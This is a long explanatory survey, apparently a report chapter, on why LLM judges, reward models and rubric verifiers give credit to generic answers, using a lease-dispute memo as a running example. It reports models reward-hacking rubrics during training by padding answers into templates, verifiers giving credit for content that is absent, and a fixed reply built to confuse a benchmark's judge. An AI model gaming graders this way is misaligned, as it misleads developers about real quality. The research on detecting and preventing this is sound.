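At curl, some of the patches that came with Anthropic's 45 reports were almost exactly what the project needed, but more often a maintainer had to study the long report and write the fix. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, described a steep rise in proposed changes made with AI. Their quality varied, and many contributors submitted long generated explanations, in some cases perhaps because they did not understand the changes. The project responded by limiting each contributor to two open proposals. These are one maintainer's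 observations, and they do not show how many of the weaker patches passed the tests or why they were inadequate.

### Tests that check nothing

When a model writes both a program and its tests, passing the tests may show very little about whether the program is correct. Suppose a program calculates how many days' rent a tenant owes after giving short notice. A test could check only that the result is a number no lower than zero. It has the form of a test, but it would pass even if the program answered "0" for every tenant. It is also generic, since almost the same test would suit any program that returns a number. A useful test would check that a tenant who gives 45 days' notice instead of 60 owes 15 days' rent, and that one who gives 75 days' notice owes none.

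CP-SynC-XL shows what happens when a model gets feedback only from checks of this kind. Wang and colleagues wrote the checks to get the programs running before the real evaluation. They ran each program on a small instance, then on a harder one with a time limit. If it failed, they sent the error to the model, which could revise the program up to four times. Neither check tested whether the answer was correct, so a program that instantly put every square in the same corner could pass both.

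In plain Python, these revisions raised accuracy only from 40.3% to 41.8%. They mostly repaired crashes, timeouts and formatting errors, the only faults the checks could report. A program that left out one of the problem's rules ran without an error, so nothing prompted the model to revise it.

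## Why AI judges and reward models miss the failure

Developers can't test a memo by running it, as they can a program, so they often have another model grade it. An LLM judge receives instructions, the task and one or two outputs, and replies with a score or a choice. A reward model typically receives the task and one output as a single text, and a small final layer converts the model's internal representation of that text into a number.

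If a developer gives a grader the client's question but not the lease and the email, the grader can't tell whether a memo used them. But even a grader with the whole file can give a score that hardly depends on it, much as GPT-4o gave the Polish judgments high marks even though it had the official answers.

### A score in two parts

A score can depend on the response's own qualities, such as length and polish, and on how well the response fits the case. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, write this as a sum:

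$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{free}}(y) + r_{\text{match}}(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, including any case material, and $y$ is the response. The *prompt-free* part, $r_{\text{free}}$, is the same for every prompt, while the *prompt-related* part, $r_{\text{match}}$, changes with the prompt. A form-based grader's score has only the prompt-free part.

The usual way of training reward models allows them to neglect the prompt. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask people which they prefer. The model converts the gap between the two rewards, $\Delta r = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$, into the probability that people prefer $y_1$:

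$$\sigma(\Delta r) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta r}}$$

Training a reward model raises its score for the response people chose relative to the one they rejected. A given pair of responses usually appears with only one prompt, so the model can learn to score the chosen response higher without using the prompt. If people chose the longer memo in 80 of 100 disputes, a reward model that always scores the longer memo higher gets 80 right.

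Mao and colleagues found signs of this in QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model. They took pairs of responses from its training data, replaced the original prompts with random ones, and used the model to score the responses again. The gaps between the two scores stayed centred near their original values, so on average the higher-scoring response kept its lead even though neither response was written for the new prompt.

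To measure the prompt-free part, one might average a response's reward over many prompts. This doesn't work, because training on pairs fixes only the differences between responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 points to every response to one prompt would leave all those differences unchanged. Mao and colleagues therefore work with the gap between two responses. They look for the prompt-free gap $g$ that, once subtracted, leaves no overall preference across prompts:

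$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\sigma(\Delta r(x) - g)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The average gives more weight to prompts that were more likely to produce these two responses. The left side falls steadily as $g$ rises, so a computer can find $g$ by trial and error without training another model.

Suppose a long, polished memo concludes that the tenant owes rent, and a short one concludes that she owes nothing. Two equally likely files differ only in whether they contain the agent's email, which makes the short memo correct. A reward model prefers the long memo by 3 points without the email and by 1 point with it. The prompt-free gap is the average of the two, 2 points. Subtracting it leaves a 1-point preference for the long memo without the email and a 1-point preference for the short memo with it. This remaining preference changes with the email as it should, but the 2 points for the long memo's form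 outweigh it, so the reward model still picks the wrong memo when the file contains the email.

A generic memo doesn't conflict with either file, so the prompt-related part of its score would change little between them. Its ranking would depend mostly on its form.

Mao and colleagues also tested whether reducing prompt-free preferences improves a reward model. They made a training set in which people had preferred the longer response in 80% of pairs. A small model trained on it in the usual way soon learned to favour length and scored 50.6% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. When the researchers instead prioritised pairs with small prompt-free gaps, the score rose to 55.8%.

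Another experiment added copies of some pairs with the preference reversed and an instruction such as "Give a response that is as short as possible" attached to the prompt. Only a model that used the instruction could get both versions right. With these copies, the usual method's score fell from 52.0% to 46.4%, while the new method scored 51.6%. On a large set of ordinary preference data, the new method raised a Llama-3-8B reward model's score from 72% to 82%.

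These results are good causal evidence for the training method, but the split is approximate. The researchers assume that the two parts add together, and for most datasets they also have to assume how likely other prompts were to produce the same responses. They warn that the prompt-related part is too inaccurate to use as a score on its own.

### Choosing solutions without the question

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how well reward models choose correct solutions when the question is missing or wrong. The reward models they tested estimate whether a solution is correct, not which of two responses people prefer. A language model wrote several solutions to each mathematics problem, and a reward model picked the one it scored highest. The researchers gave it the solutions with the right question, with no question, or with the question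 from another problem. The table shows how often the chosen solution was correct, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Solutions and reward model | No selection | Right question | No question | Another question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 by Llama 3.2 1B, Llama reward model scoring whole solutions | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| 8 by Llama 3.2 1B, Llama reward model scoring steps | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |
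| 16 by Qwen2.5-Math 7B, 1.5B Skywork reward model | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| 16 by Qwen2.5-Math 7B, 7B Skywork reward model | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |

Without the question, the reward models kept 71% to 93% of the improvement from selection. When given a different question, they lost at least half of that improvement, and the two Llama reward models did slightly worse than no selection. The Llama results are more informative because selection added only 2 to 3 points to the Qwen solutions, and differences of a few tenths could be chance.

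A worked solution usually repeats much of the question. If it begins "the cars approach each other at 60 + 70 = 130 km/h", a grader that doesn't see the question can still infer the problem and check the arithmetic, but it can't tell that the question had the cars driving apart. If the grader is shown a different question instead, all the solutions conflict with it, so the scores are little help in identifying the correct one.

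Xu and colleagues also replaced the numbers in the questions with random ones and left the solutions unchanged. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, this changed the scores more than removing or swapping the question did. They conclude that reward models check consistency and do not understand the problem. But this result supports a more favorable view of the models, because changing the numbers usually makes the old solution wrong, and a good grader's score should then change too.

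The results suggest that reward models penalize answers more readily for contradicting the case than for ignoring it. They give a lower score to a solution that contradicts the question, but choose between solutions almost as well when the question is left out. The generic lease memo contradicts nothing in the client's file, so checking for contradictions would not catch it.

That is an inference from results on mathematics, and Xu and colleagues did not test generic answers. A mathematics solution can hardly be generic, because it has to use particular numbers, and a solution that is sound throughout is usually correct. A memo can be sound throughout and still omit the agent's email, so checking a memo on its own should be much less reliable than checking a solution that way. The reward models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and were released in 2024.

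### Recognizing which prompt a response answers

More recent evidence seems to point the other way. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, scored each response with its own prompt and with four random prompts from the same dataset. For six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, 88–99% of responses scored highest with their own prompt, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

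The researchers repeated the test with a stock reply that thanked the user and promised to help, which suited every prompt equally well. The original prompt won only 19–21% of the time, so the models had earlier been matching prompts to the content of the responses, not just giving certain prompts higher scores.

This is consistent with the finding that gaps between responses stay about the same when the prompt changes. Suppose a reward model scores two lease memos 8 and 6 when they are paired with the client's file, and 3 and 1 when they are paired with a request for a cake recipe. The lower scores show that the model detects the mismatch, but it still scores the same memo 2 points higher. As Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note, comparing gaps cancels any change that both responses share. Their result also fits the mathematics study, in which attaching the wrong question did far more harm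 than removing the right one.

Random prompts are also an easy test, since a few words about the subject can be enough to rule them out. The researchers tried a harder test with prompts about related tasks that asked for something else. Random prompts lowered the scores by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations on average, and related prompts by 1.1 to 2.6. Five of the six models were less sensitive to the related prompts. The generic lease memo would pass both tests because it addresses a notice dispute. A test would have to pair the memo with the file of another notice dispute to expose it.

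The small open judges that Nik Khah and Bahreini tested were much worse at picking the story that fitted a prompt. But those judges compared different stories for the same prompt, so good writing could outweigh a poor fit. In the *Poolwise* test, only the prompt changed. Comparing a generic memo with a grounded one is more like the story test.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also show that training on pairs allows a model to neglect the prompt but doesn't force it to. They trained versions of a small Qwen3 model on the same data with different methods. A wrong prompt lowered scores by about 2.0 standard deviations when the model was trained on pairs, and by about 2.8 when it was trained to predict people's numerical ratings.

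When the researchers replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, reward models lost nearly all ability to tell which prompts had received good answers. The correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating fell from 0.40–0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. On math problems, removing the question made little difference, but the reward model only had to choose among solutions to the same problem. The researchers caution that a fixed instruction may be unlike anything the models saw in training.

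Two current LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, also gave scores that depended heavily on features of the responses. On one dataset, about half the variation in their scores was between prompts, and the rest was among responses to the same prompt. Almost none of the variation in human ratings was between prompts. The judges' between-prompt share changed by less than 0.06 when the same fixed instruction replaced every prompt. The remaining differences between the original prompts' scores could then come only from the responses, perhaps because responses to one prompt tend to share a subject and format.

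### Nonsense essays and a fixed reply

Automatic graders rewarded form long before language models. In 2014, Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built the BABEL generator, which turned up to three keywords into a grammatical but meaningless essay. Commercial essay-scoring software gave such essays high marks. The software measured features such as length and vocabulary but could not check whether an argument made sense.

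A later result sounds similar but has a different cause. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted the same reply to every instruction. After the benchmark's adjustment for length, that reply won 86.5% of the comparisons, while the best verified model at the time won 57.5%.

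The reply won because the researchers had designed it to confuse the judge about which text to compare, which an ordinary generic answer does not do. When Zheng and colleagues tried fixed replies that only praised their own accuracy, relevance and completeness, these won less than 1% of the time. So even a 2023 GPT-4 model could reject an answer that ignored the question entirely. The generic lease memo is harder to reject because it answers the lawyer's question in general terms.

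### What judges favour

A judge may also notice that one memo is more specific and still choose the other. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates what judges perceive from how much weight they give it. In the study, 21 LLM judges chose the better response in 50,013 pairs, then compared the responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and specificity. They made each attribute comparison twice, with the responses in opposite orders, because judges sometimes favour whichever comes first.

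In one pair, both responses gave advice on working out at home. All 19 judges in the main analysis rated the second response more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer rated the first more insightful. Yet 8 judges preferred the first response overall and 11 preferred the second. Specificity here means concrete detail, which may not fit the person asking, but the example shows that judges can recognize a quality and still prefer the response that has less of it.

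Cao and colleagues estimated how much weight a judge gave each attribute by fitting a formula that predicts the judge's choices from its attribute comparisons. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. The weights describe the judges' choices but do not show how the models compute those choices.

The judges' choices matched the datasets' reference labels 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing between two responses. Kimi K3, the best of the 21, reached 73%. Many of the labels record people's or AI models' preferences, so a mismatch is not always an error. Cao and colleagues then kept each judge's attribute comparisons and changed only the weights, fitting them separately for each dataset. Agreement rose to 72% on pairs they had not used for fitting, and all 21 judges improved.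 The judges' comparisons had evidently captured qualities that mattered for these labels, but their original weights did not reflect how much each quality mattered.

Changing how much weight a judge gives an attribute can't correct a mistake about which response has more of it, and judges assessed some of the most important attributes inconsistently. The table shows how often two judges agreed on which response had more of an attribute when they chose different winners.

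| Attribute | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 91.5% |
| Hallucination rate | 89.2% |
| Strategy quality | 68.4% |
| Correctness of the final answer | 66.0% |
| Factual accuracy | 64.2% |

These figures include only comparisons in which both judges gave a clear answer that did not depend on the order of the responses. Judges agreed least on the attributes that can require working through the task. The same weakness would matter for the lease memos, where the right conclusion depends on what the agent's email means.

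### Finding the few poor outputs

Most studies of AI judges test whether they can pick the better of two responses. A law firm reviewing AI-written memos instead needs to find the few bad ones in a set that may be mostly good. *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem for long texts. Both LLM judges and crowdworkers found the task difficult, although the models did better overall. Panels of leading models agreed more closely with developers' judgments than panels of cheaper models did, so adding more cheap judges may not adequately replace better ones.

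An AI judge's warnings are less reliable when the failure is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 memos are generic, and a judge flags 80% of the generic memos and 10% of the good ones. It flags 40 generic memos and 95 good ones, so about 70% of its warnings are false. If the firm read all 135 flagged memos, it would find 40 generic ones and still miss the other 10.

### Training reward models to use the prompt

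Many methods for improving reward models try to remove a known bias, such as a preference for longer answers. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* points out that this is difficult because a better answer often does need more words. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* divides a model's internal representation into features that matter for the reward and features that don't, such as length or flattery, and lets the reward depend only on the first group.

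Removing a reward model's bias towards length does not by itself make it use the facts of the case. Lu, Yang and colleagues make this criticism of most earlier methods in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. They train a separate component to reconstruct a representation of the prompt's intent from the answer alone, and use the size of its error to guide the reward model's training.

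For generic memos, the value of this method would depend on how detailed the representation of intent is. If it includes only that a tenant is asking about short notice, a generic memo is enough to reconstruct it. Even if it also includes the 45 days and the email, a memo could satisfy it just by repeating those facts.

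## Checklists that generic answers pass, and checklists they fail

Instead of asking a judge for an overall opinion, a developer can write a rubric and have a verifier check each criterion. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark of legal and financial questions, use a common formula for the score:

$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i g_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $g_i$ is 1 if the verifier marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. Some criteria describe faults and have negative weights, so meeting them lowers the score. An answer with every desired quality and no faults scores 1.

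Suppose a law firm grades memos on the lease dispute with ten criteria of equal weight:

| Criterion | Generic memo | Grounded memo |
|---|---|---|
| Has the usual parts of a legal memo | Yes | Yes |
| Uses clear, professional language | Yes | Yes |
| States that a lease can require notice | Yes | Yes |
| Explains that short notice can leave a tenant owing rent | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions that a landlord can waive the requirement | Yes | Yes |
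| Tells the reader to check the lease | Yes | Yes |
| Does not overstate how certain the outcome is | Yes | Yes |
| Calculates that the notice was 15 days short | No | Yes |
| Explains whether the agent's email could excuse the shortfall | No | Yes |
| Concludes what the client owes and on what conditions | No | Yes |

The generic memo scores 0.7, because any competent memo on notice meets the first seven criteria. A third memo that included the shortfall calculation but left out the email would score 0.8, even though it might lead the client to pay rent she doesn't owe.

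Before the firm uses the rubric, it can test whether generic answers pass by scoring a blind baseline. It asks a model for a memo on whether a tenant who gave notice owes rent, but leaves out the lease, the notice and the email. If the blind memo scores 0.7, a score of 0.7 is no evidence that a memo used the file. The results for each criterion also show which ones a writer can meet without the facts. One blind memo might meet a criterion by luck, so the firm should average several.

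If the average blind score is $b$ and a memo scores $s$, the firm can report $(s-b)/(1-b)$, the share of the points above $b$ that the memo earned. With $b$ at 0.7, the generic memo gets 0, the memo that overlooked the email gets 0.33 and the grounded memo gets 1. The firm can keep the first seven criteria, since a memo that misstates the rule is also bad.

General criteria are also easier to meet in practice. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored 11 leading models on 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 criteria. The models met 60.2% of the general criteria on communication, disclaimers and safety, but only 38.8% of the criteria on the clinical content of the case, and every model showed a gap. Naming the right dose of a drug is also harder than adding a disclaimer, so the gap does not prove that the models ignored the details of the cases.

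To stop answers from scoring well on scattered criteria, the researchers give no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten, the average for physicians' own answers. In about half of the cases, an answer could reach ten on general criteria alone, but only about 1% of the models' answers that reached ten had no case-specific content. The other 99% needed only one case-specific point each, so they may still be mostly generic.

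### What a model learns from a rubric

Weaknesses in a rubric matter more when developers use it for training, because the model then has thousands of chances to find them. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, and training increased the likelihood of those that scored above the average for that prompt.

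The researchers ran the training with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then checked the same answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training verifier had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected. They call this the *exploitation rate*.

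| Verifier used in training | Field | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical training with the weak verifier, about two-thirds of the newly credited points were wrong by the panel's unanimous judgment. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern. It also appeared on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physician-written rubrics that OpenAI released in 2025. On that benchmark, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong verifier kept improving.

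Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the verifier's mistake. The last column applies each mistake to the lease memo.

| Verifier's mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credits an answer that meets only part of a criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the shortfall and the rent due, but the memo gives only the shortfall |
| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The memo explains the rule, and the verifier supplies the conclusion itself |
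| Matches the answer too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion asks about the agent's email, but the memo discusses waiver in general |

The third mistake would let the generic memo pass even a well-written criterion. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same.

The study also proposes a warning sign that doesn't need a panel. The researchers had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped narrowing midway through training, within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, although the training score was still rising. But this signal tracks only how well answers meet the rubric, so it can't reveal that the rubric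 has the wrong criteria.

To test for that problem, the panel compared the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained with the strong verifier. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

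Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, held 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. Criteria that check whether claims are correct or penalize unwanted content held only 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and penalty criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. A model could therefore gain by adding material and lose little if some of it was wrong or irrelevant. The physician-written rubrics in HealthBench give presence criteria less weight, but still 76.1%.

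Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this analysis is correlational. They did not train a model on rubrics with a different balance of criteria, and they ran each setup only once. The analysis also measures padding and error, which overlap only partly with genericness. A long answer with several mistakes may still deal closely with the patient. The generic lease memo is short and accurate. Presence criteria can also be specific to the case, such as the one requiring an explanation of the agent's email.

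### Criteria that name the fact and its consequence

The most direct remedy is to write criteria that an answer can't meet without using the material facts. A memo could meet the criterion "Mentions the agent's email" just by reciting the email. A better criterion includes both the fact and its consequence: "Explains that the email may excuse the 15-day shortfall if the agent had authority to bind the landlord."

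PRBench contains many criteria of this kind. One of its categories for legal answers is the application of law to the facts, which the generic memo omits. In a sample task, a New Hampshire police officer searched a man's house without a warrant. The man recorded the officer on his phone, and the officer arrested him in his driveway. He is charged with felony wiretapping, and his lawyer asks how to defend him.

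The rubric gives 10 points for stating that people have a constitutional right to record police working in public, which could appear in any memo on the subject. It gives another 8 for explaining that this officer had no reason to think he would go unrecorded in a public driveway. It also has a large penalty for mentioning stock pretrial defences, such as the right to a speedy trial. A penalty like this directly targets generic output by deducting points for advice that suits most criminal cases but doesn't help in the one at hand.

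Experts don't always write criteria this way. In a sample finance task, a user asks what warning signs to set in case a bank's liquidity ratio, a measure of its ready cash, comes close to failing. Two of the most heavily weighted criteria require the formula for the ratio and at least three numerical triggers, both of which a generic plan for any bank could include.

Such rubrics need a lot of expert labour. In PRBench, 182 professionals contributed to 19,356 criteria for 1,100 tasks. A second expert reviewed each task, and independent experts later agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. The effort also made grading more reliable. OpenAI's small o4-mini model agreed with experts on whether answers met the criteria about as well as experts agreed with each other (kappa 0.60 versus 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

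HealthBench is larger, with 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Its successor, HealthBench Professional, has only 525 tasks, selected from 15,079 conversations with clinicians, according to *MDIA* (2026). Physicians wrote criteria for each case. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that the benchmark also adjusts scores for length, which discourages padding.

A design that takes less work uses one checklist for many cases and gets the case-specific content from an expert's answer to each. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair, et al., 2025) applies this design to 11 professional tasks, such as summarizing a lawsuit or writing a clinical note. One checklist item might be the remedy the plaintiff seeks. A model extracts the output's description of the remedy, and a judge compares it with the description in the expert's answer. An output that discusses remedies in general would cover the item but get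 no credit for it.

Coverage can be misleading. The models addressed more than 67% of the required items, but their best average F1 score for matching the references was only 26.8%. F1 combines the share of the output's items that the reference supports with the share of the reference's items that the output contains. For summaries of companies' environmental and social reports, outputs that covered more items tended to match the reference less well. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and an item could fail for being false or incomplete, not only for being generic. The design also saves only some expert time. The checklist for lawsuit summaries took experts more than 10 hours to create, and a skilled lawyer can take just as long to summarize one complex lawsuit.

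An expert's answer may score poorly on an expert's rubric. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) found that expert rubrics scored physicians' answers higher than deliberately worsened ones only about 60% of the time. In ClinConsensus, physicians' answers met only 34% of the criteria. A physician may leave out points that a colleague would list in a rubric, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean an answer ignored the case. A developer can check whether a rubric underrates good answers by scoring answers known to be good as well as blind ones.

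### Groups of criteria that must all hold

Even a rubric with good criteria can give the generic memo a high score, because a weighted sum lets points from easy criteria make up for a missed one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) tested whether changing only how the points are combined would help. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on medical prompts with rubrics and scored it on HealthBench in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on criteria written for each conversation. *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria that physicians agreed to use across conversations, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

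Training with a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required the answer not to bury the referral in text. A criterion can therefore be useful across many cases if it checks the decision that each one requires.

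The researchers could already see the incentive when they edited the untrained model's answers. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing alone changed the score by about a point, so that loss was no bigger than noise.

Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

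$$s_{\text{grouped}} = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i\in G_k} g_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

$G_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, and $W_k$ is their total weight. The product is 1 only if every $g_i$ in the group is 1. For a criterion that describes a fault, $g_i$ is 1 here when the answer avoids the fault. ProRubric also gives each group a *failure clause*, which cancels the group's points if the answer does something specified, such as delaying urgent care.

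The ten criteria for the lease memo could form four groups:

- *Notice* (3 points): states the rule, explains that the tenant may owe rent and calculates the 15-day shortfall.
- *Waiver* (2 points): mentions waiver and explains the effect of the agent's email.
- *Advice* (3 points): tells the reader to check the lease, doesn't overstate certainty and concludes what the client owes.
- *Presentation* (2 points): has the usual parts and clear language.

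| Memo | Weighted sum | Grouped score |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Calculates the shortfall but overlooks the email | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Grounded | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The generic memo now earns points only for presentation, because each of the other groups contains a criterion that depends on the facts. If the firm had put the three fact-dependent criteria together in one group, the generic memo would still have scored 0.7. Grouping also can't help a rubric in which no criterion depends on the facts.

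In the experiment, the researchers compared ProRubric with other ways of combining the criteria and with changes that kept the weighted sum:

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, word for word, in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
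| Same criteria, one score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Using the same criteria in groups recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that the weighted sum caused part of the loss. It doesn't show that all the criteria in a group must hold, since a version of ProRubric with partial credit for each group did about as well, at 36.3, and so did a single score for the whole checklist. None of these methods gives points for a criterion on its own.

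None of them restored appropriateness to its starting level. The scores from separate groups are still added together, so the model can gain by adding material, and the model trained with ProRubric still gave answers more than three times as long as the untrained model's. An LLM judge scored both measures. Appropriateness also isn't the same as grounding, because a standard referral can be right for many patients.

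According to *InclusionMed*, PhysicianBench, a test of AI agents that work with patients' records, groups all the checkpoints in a case, so an agent gets credit only if it passes every one. This is suitable when all the checkpoints are necessary. But *TutorCaseBench* (2026), which tests advice on helping students with challenging behaviour, requires an answer to meet only one criterion, because its criteria describe alternative approaches to the same difficulty. Requiring several could favour broad, abstract answers over those that apply one approach well. Rubric writers should therefore group requirements only when they are all necessary.

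### Dropping criteria at random

Some rubrics contain the same general criteria for every prompt, such as "well-organized". A model can then learn a trick that earns points whatever the question, such as opening with a tidy bulleted summary. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) tries to make such tricks less reliable by removing a random part of each rubric at each training step, usually 30–50% of the criteria. The same criteria remain for all answers to a prompt, so their scores stay comparable. The final evaluation uses the full rubric.

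The experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to check progress. Without dropout, the stronger judge's medical score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. Late in training, the answers had become templates, consisting largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

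Dropping about half of the criteria raised this model's average late score from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The largest medical gain was 3 points, for a smaller model. At the final checkpoint, the 8-billion-parameter model also met 44% of the medical criteria for awareness of context, compared with 31% when no criteria were dropped. This result comes closest to showing grounding in the facts of the case, but the 4-billion-parameter model did not reproduce it. Its figure barely changed with half of the criteria dropped and fell with 30% dropped.

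Random removal can drop a criterion but leave a near-copy in place. If two criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. *Block Dropout* removes similar criteria together, so both disappear 50% of the time. It improved the stronger judge's scores further in both fields and at every model size.

Rubric Dropout mainly slows the decline late in training. The best scores during training were about the same with and without it, so a developer who could afford to run the stronger judge regularly, at about 20 times the cost of GPT-4o-mini, might do as well by stopping training when scores peak. Yang and colleagues present their explanation, that no single trick earns points reliably, as an intuition rather than an established mechanism.

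Dropout also can't correct a rubric with too many general criteria. It removes general and case-specific criteria at the same rate, so the generic lease memo would still score 0.7 on average. Dropout would help only if the model's habits came from repeatedly exploiting the same criteria.

### Changing a fact in the training case

A verifier can undermine even a well-designed rubric by crediting content the response doesn't contain. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, October 2026) calls this *vacuous credit*. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the verifier still gives it the points.

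To measure the problem, the researchers took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion during training. GPT-5.5 deleted the content that the criterion required and left the general statements in place. For comparison, it also made versions with general statements deleted instead.

| Verifier | Credit kept without the required content | Credit kept without general statements |
|---|---|---|
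| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Most of the credit did not depend on the content that was supposed to earn it. The test shows that these verifiers often accept general statements in place of the required content. It doesn't give the error rate for all answers, because it covers only answers that the verifiers had credited, and some of these may never have contained the required content.

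MetaRubric addresses this partly by giving each training prompt a twin with one relevant fact changed, such as the patient's age. Each version has its own rubric. The lease dispute, for example, could have a twin in which the agent never replied. The original rubric would require the memo to explain what the email means for the rent, while the twin's would require it to conclude that the client owes 15 days' rent. A memo that said "owes rent" every time could satisfy only the twin's criterion, and the generic memo would satisfy neither. Such pairs can also test finished outputs.

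The verifier scores each criterion on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it, then uses the lowest of the three scores. A separate small model also answers multiple-choice questions about the case using only the trained model's answer. The researchers screened the training questions with a blind baseline, discarding those the small model could answer without seeing that answer. Between stages of training, they gave more weight to the kinds of criteria that the trained model often failed. They also reworded unclear criteria, so "considers the patient's location" could become "asks for the patient's location".

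MetaRubric did better than the same basic training method with a fixed rubric and verifier in every comparison. On PubMedQA, which asks yes/no/maybe questions about medical research, accuracy rose from 72.4% to 78.4% for Qwen3-4B and from 51.6% to 72.0% for a small Gemma model. The questions have known answers, so measuring these gains doesn't require a rubric. MetaRubric's advantage over the best of three other training algorithms was much smaller, at 1.8 points for Qwen3-4B, 1.2 for the Gemma model, and only 0.2 for Qwen3-8B.

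The experiments also don't show how much the changed facts contributed, because Fan and Yoon kept the paired prompts in every version when they removed other parts of MetaRubric. Removing the checks for content and evidence lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy score on the hard part of HealthBench by 1.2 points, and freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered it by 3.2. Each result comes from a single training run, so some smaller differences could be chance. Measuring the effect of the changed facts would require the same training without the paired prompts.

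## Tests that change or remove the facts

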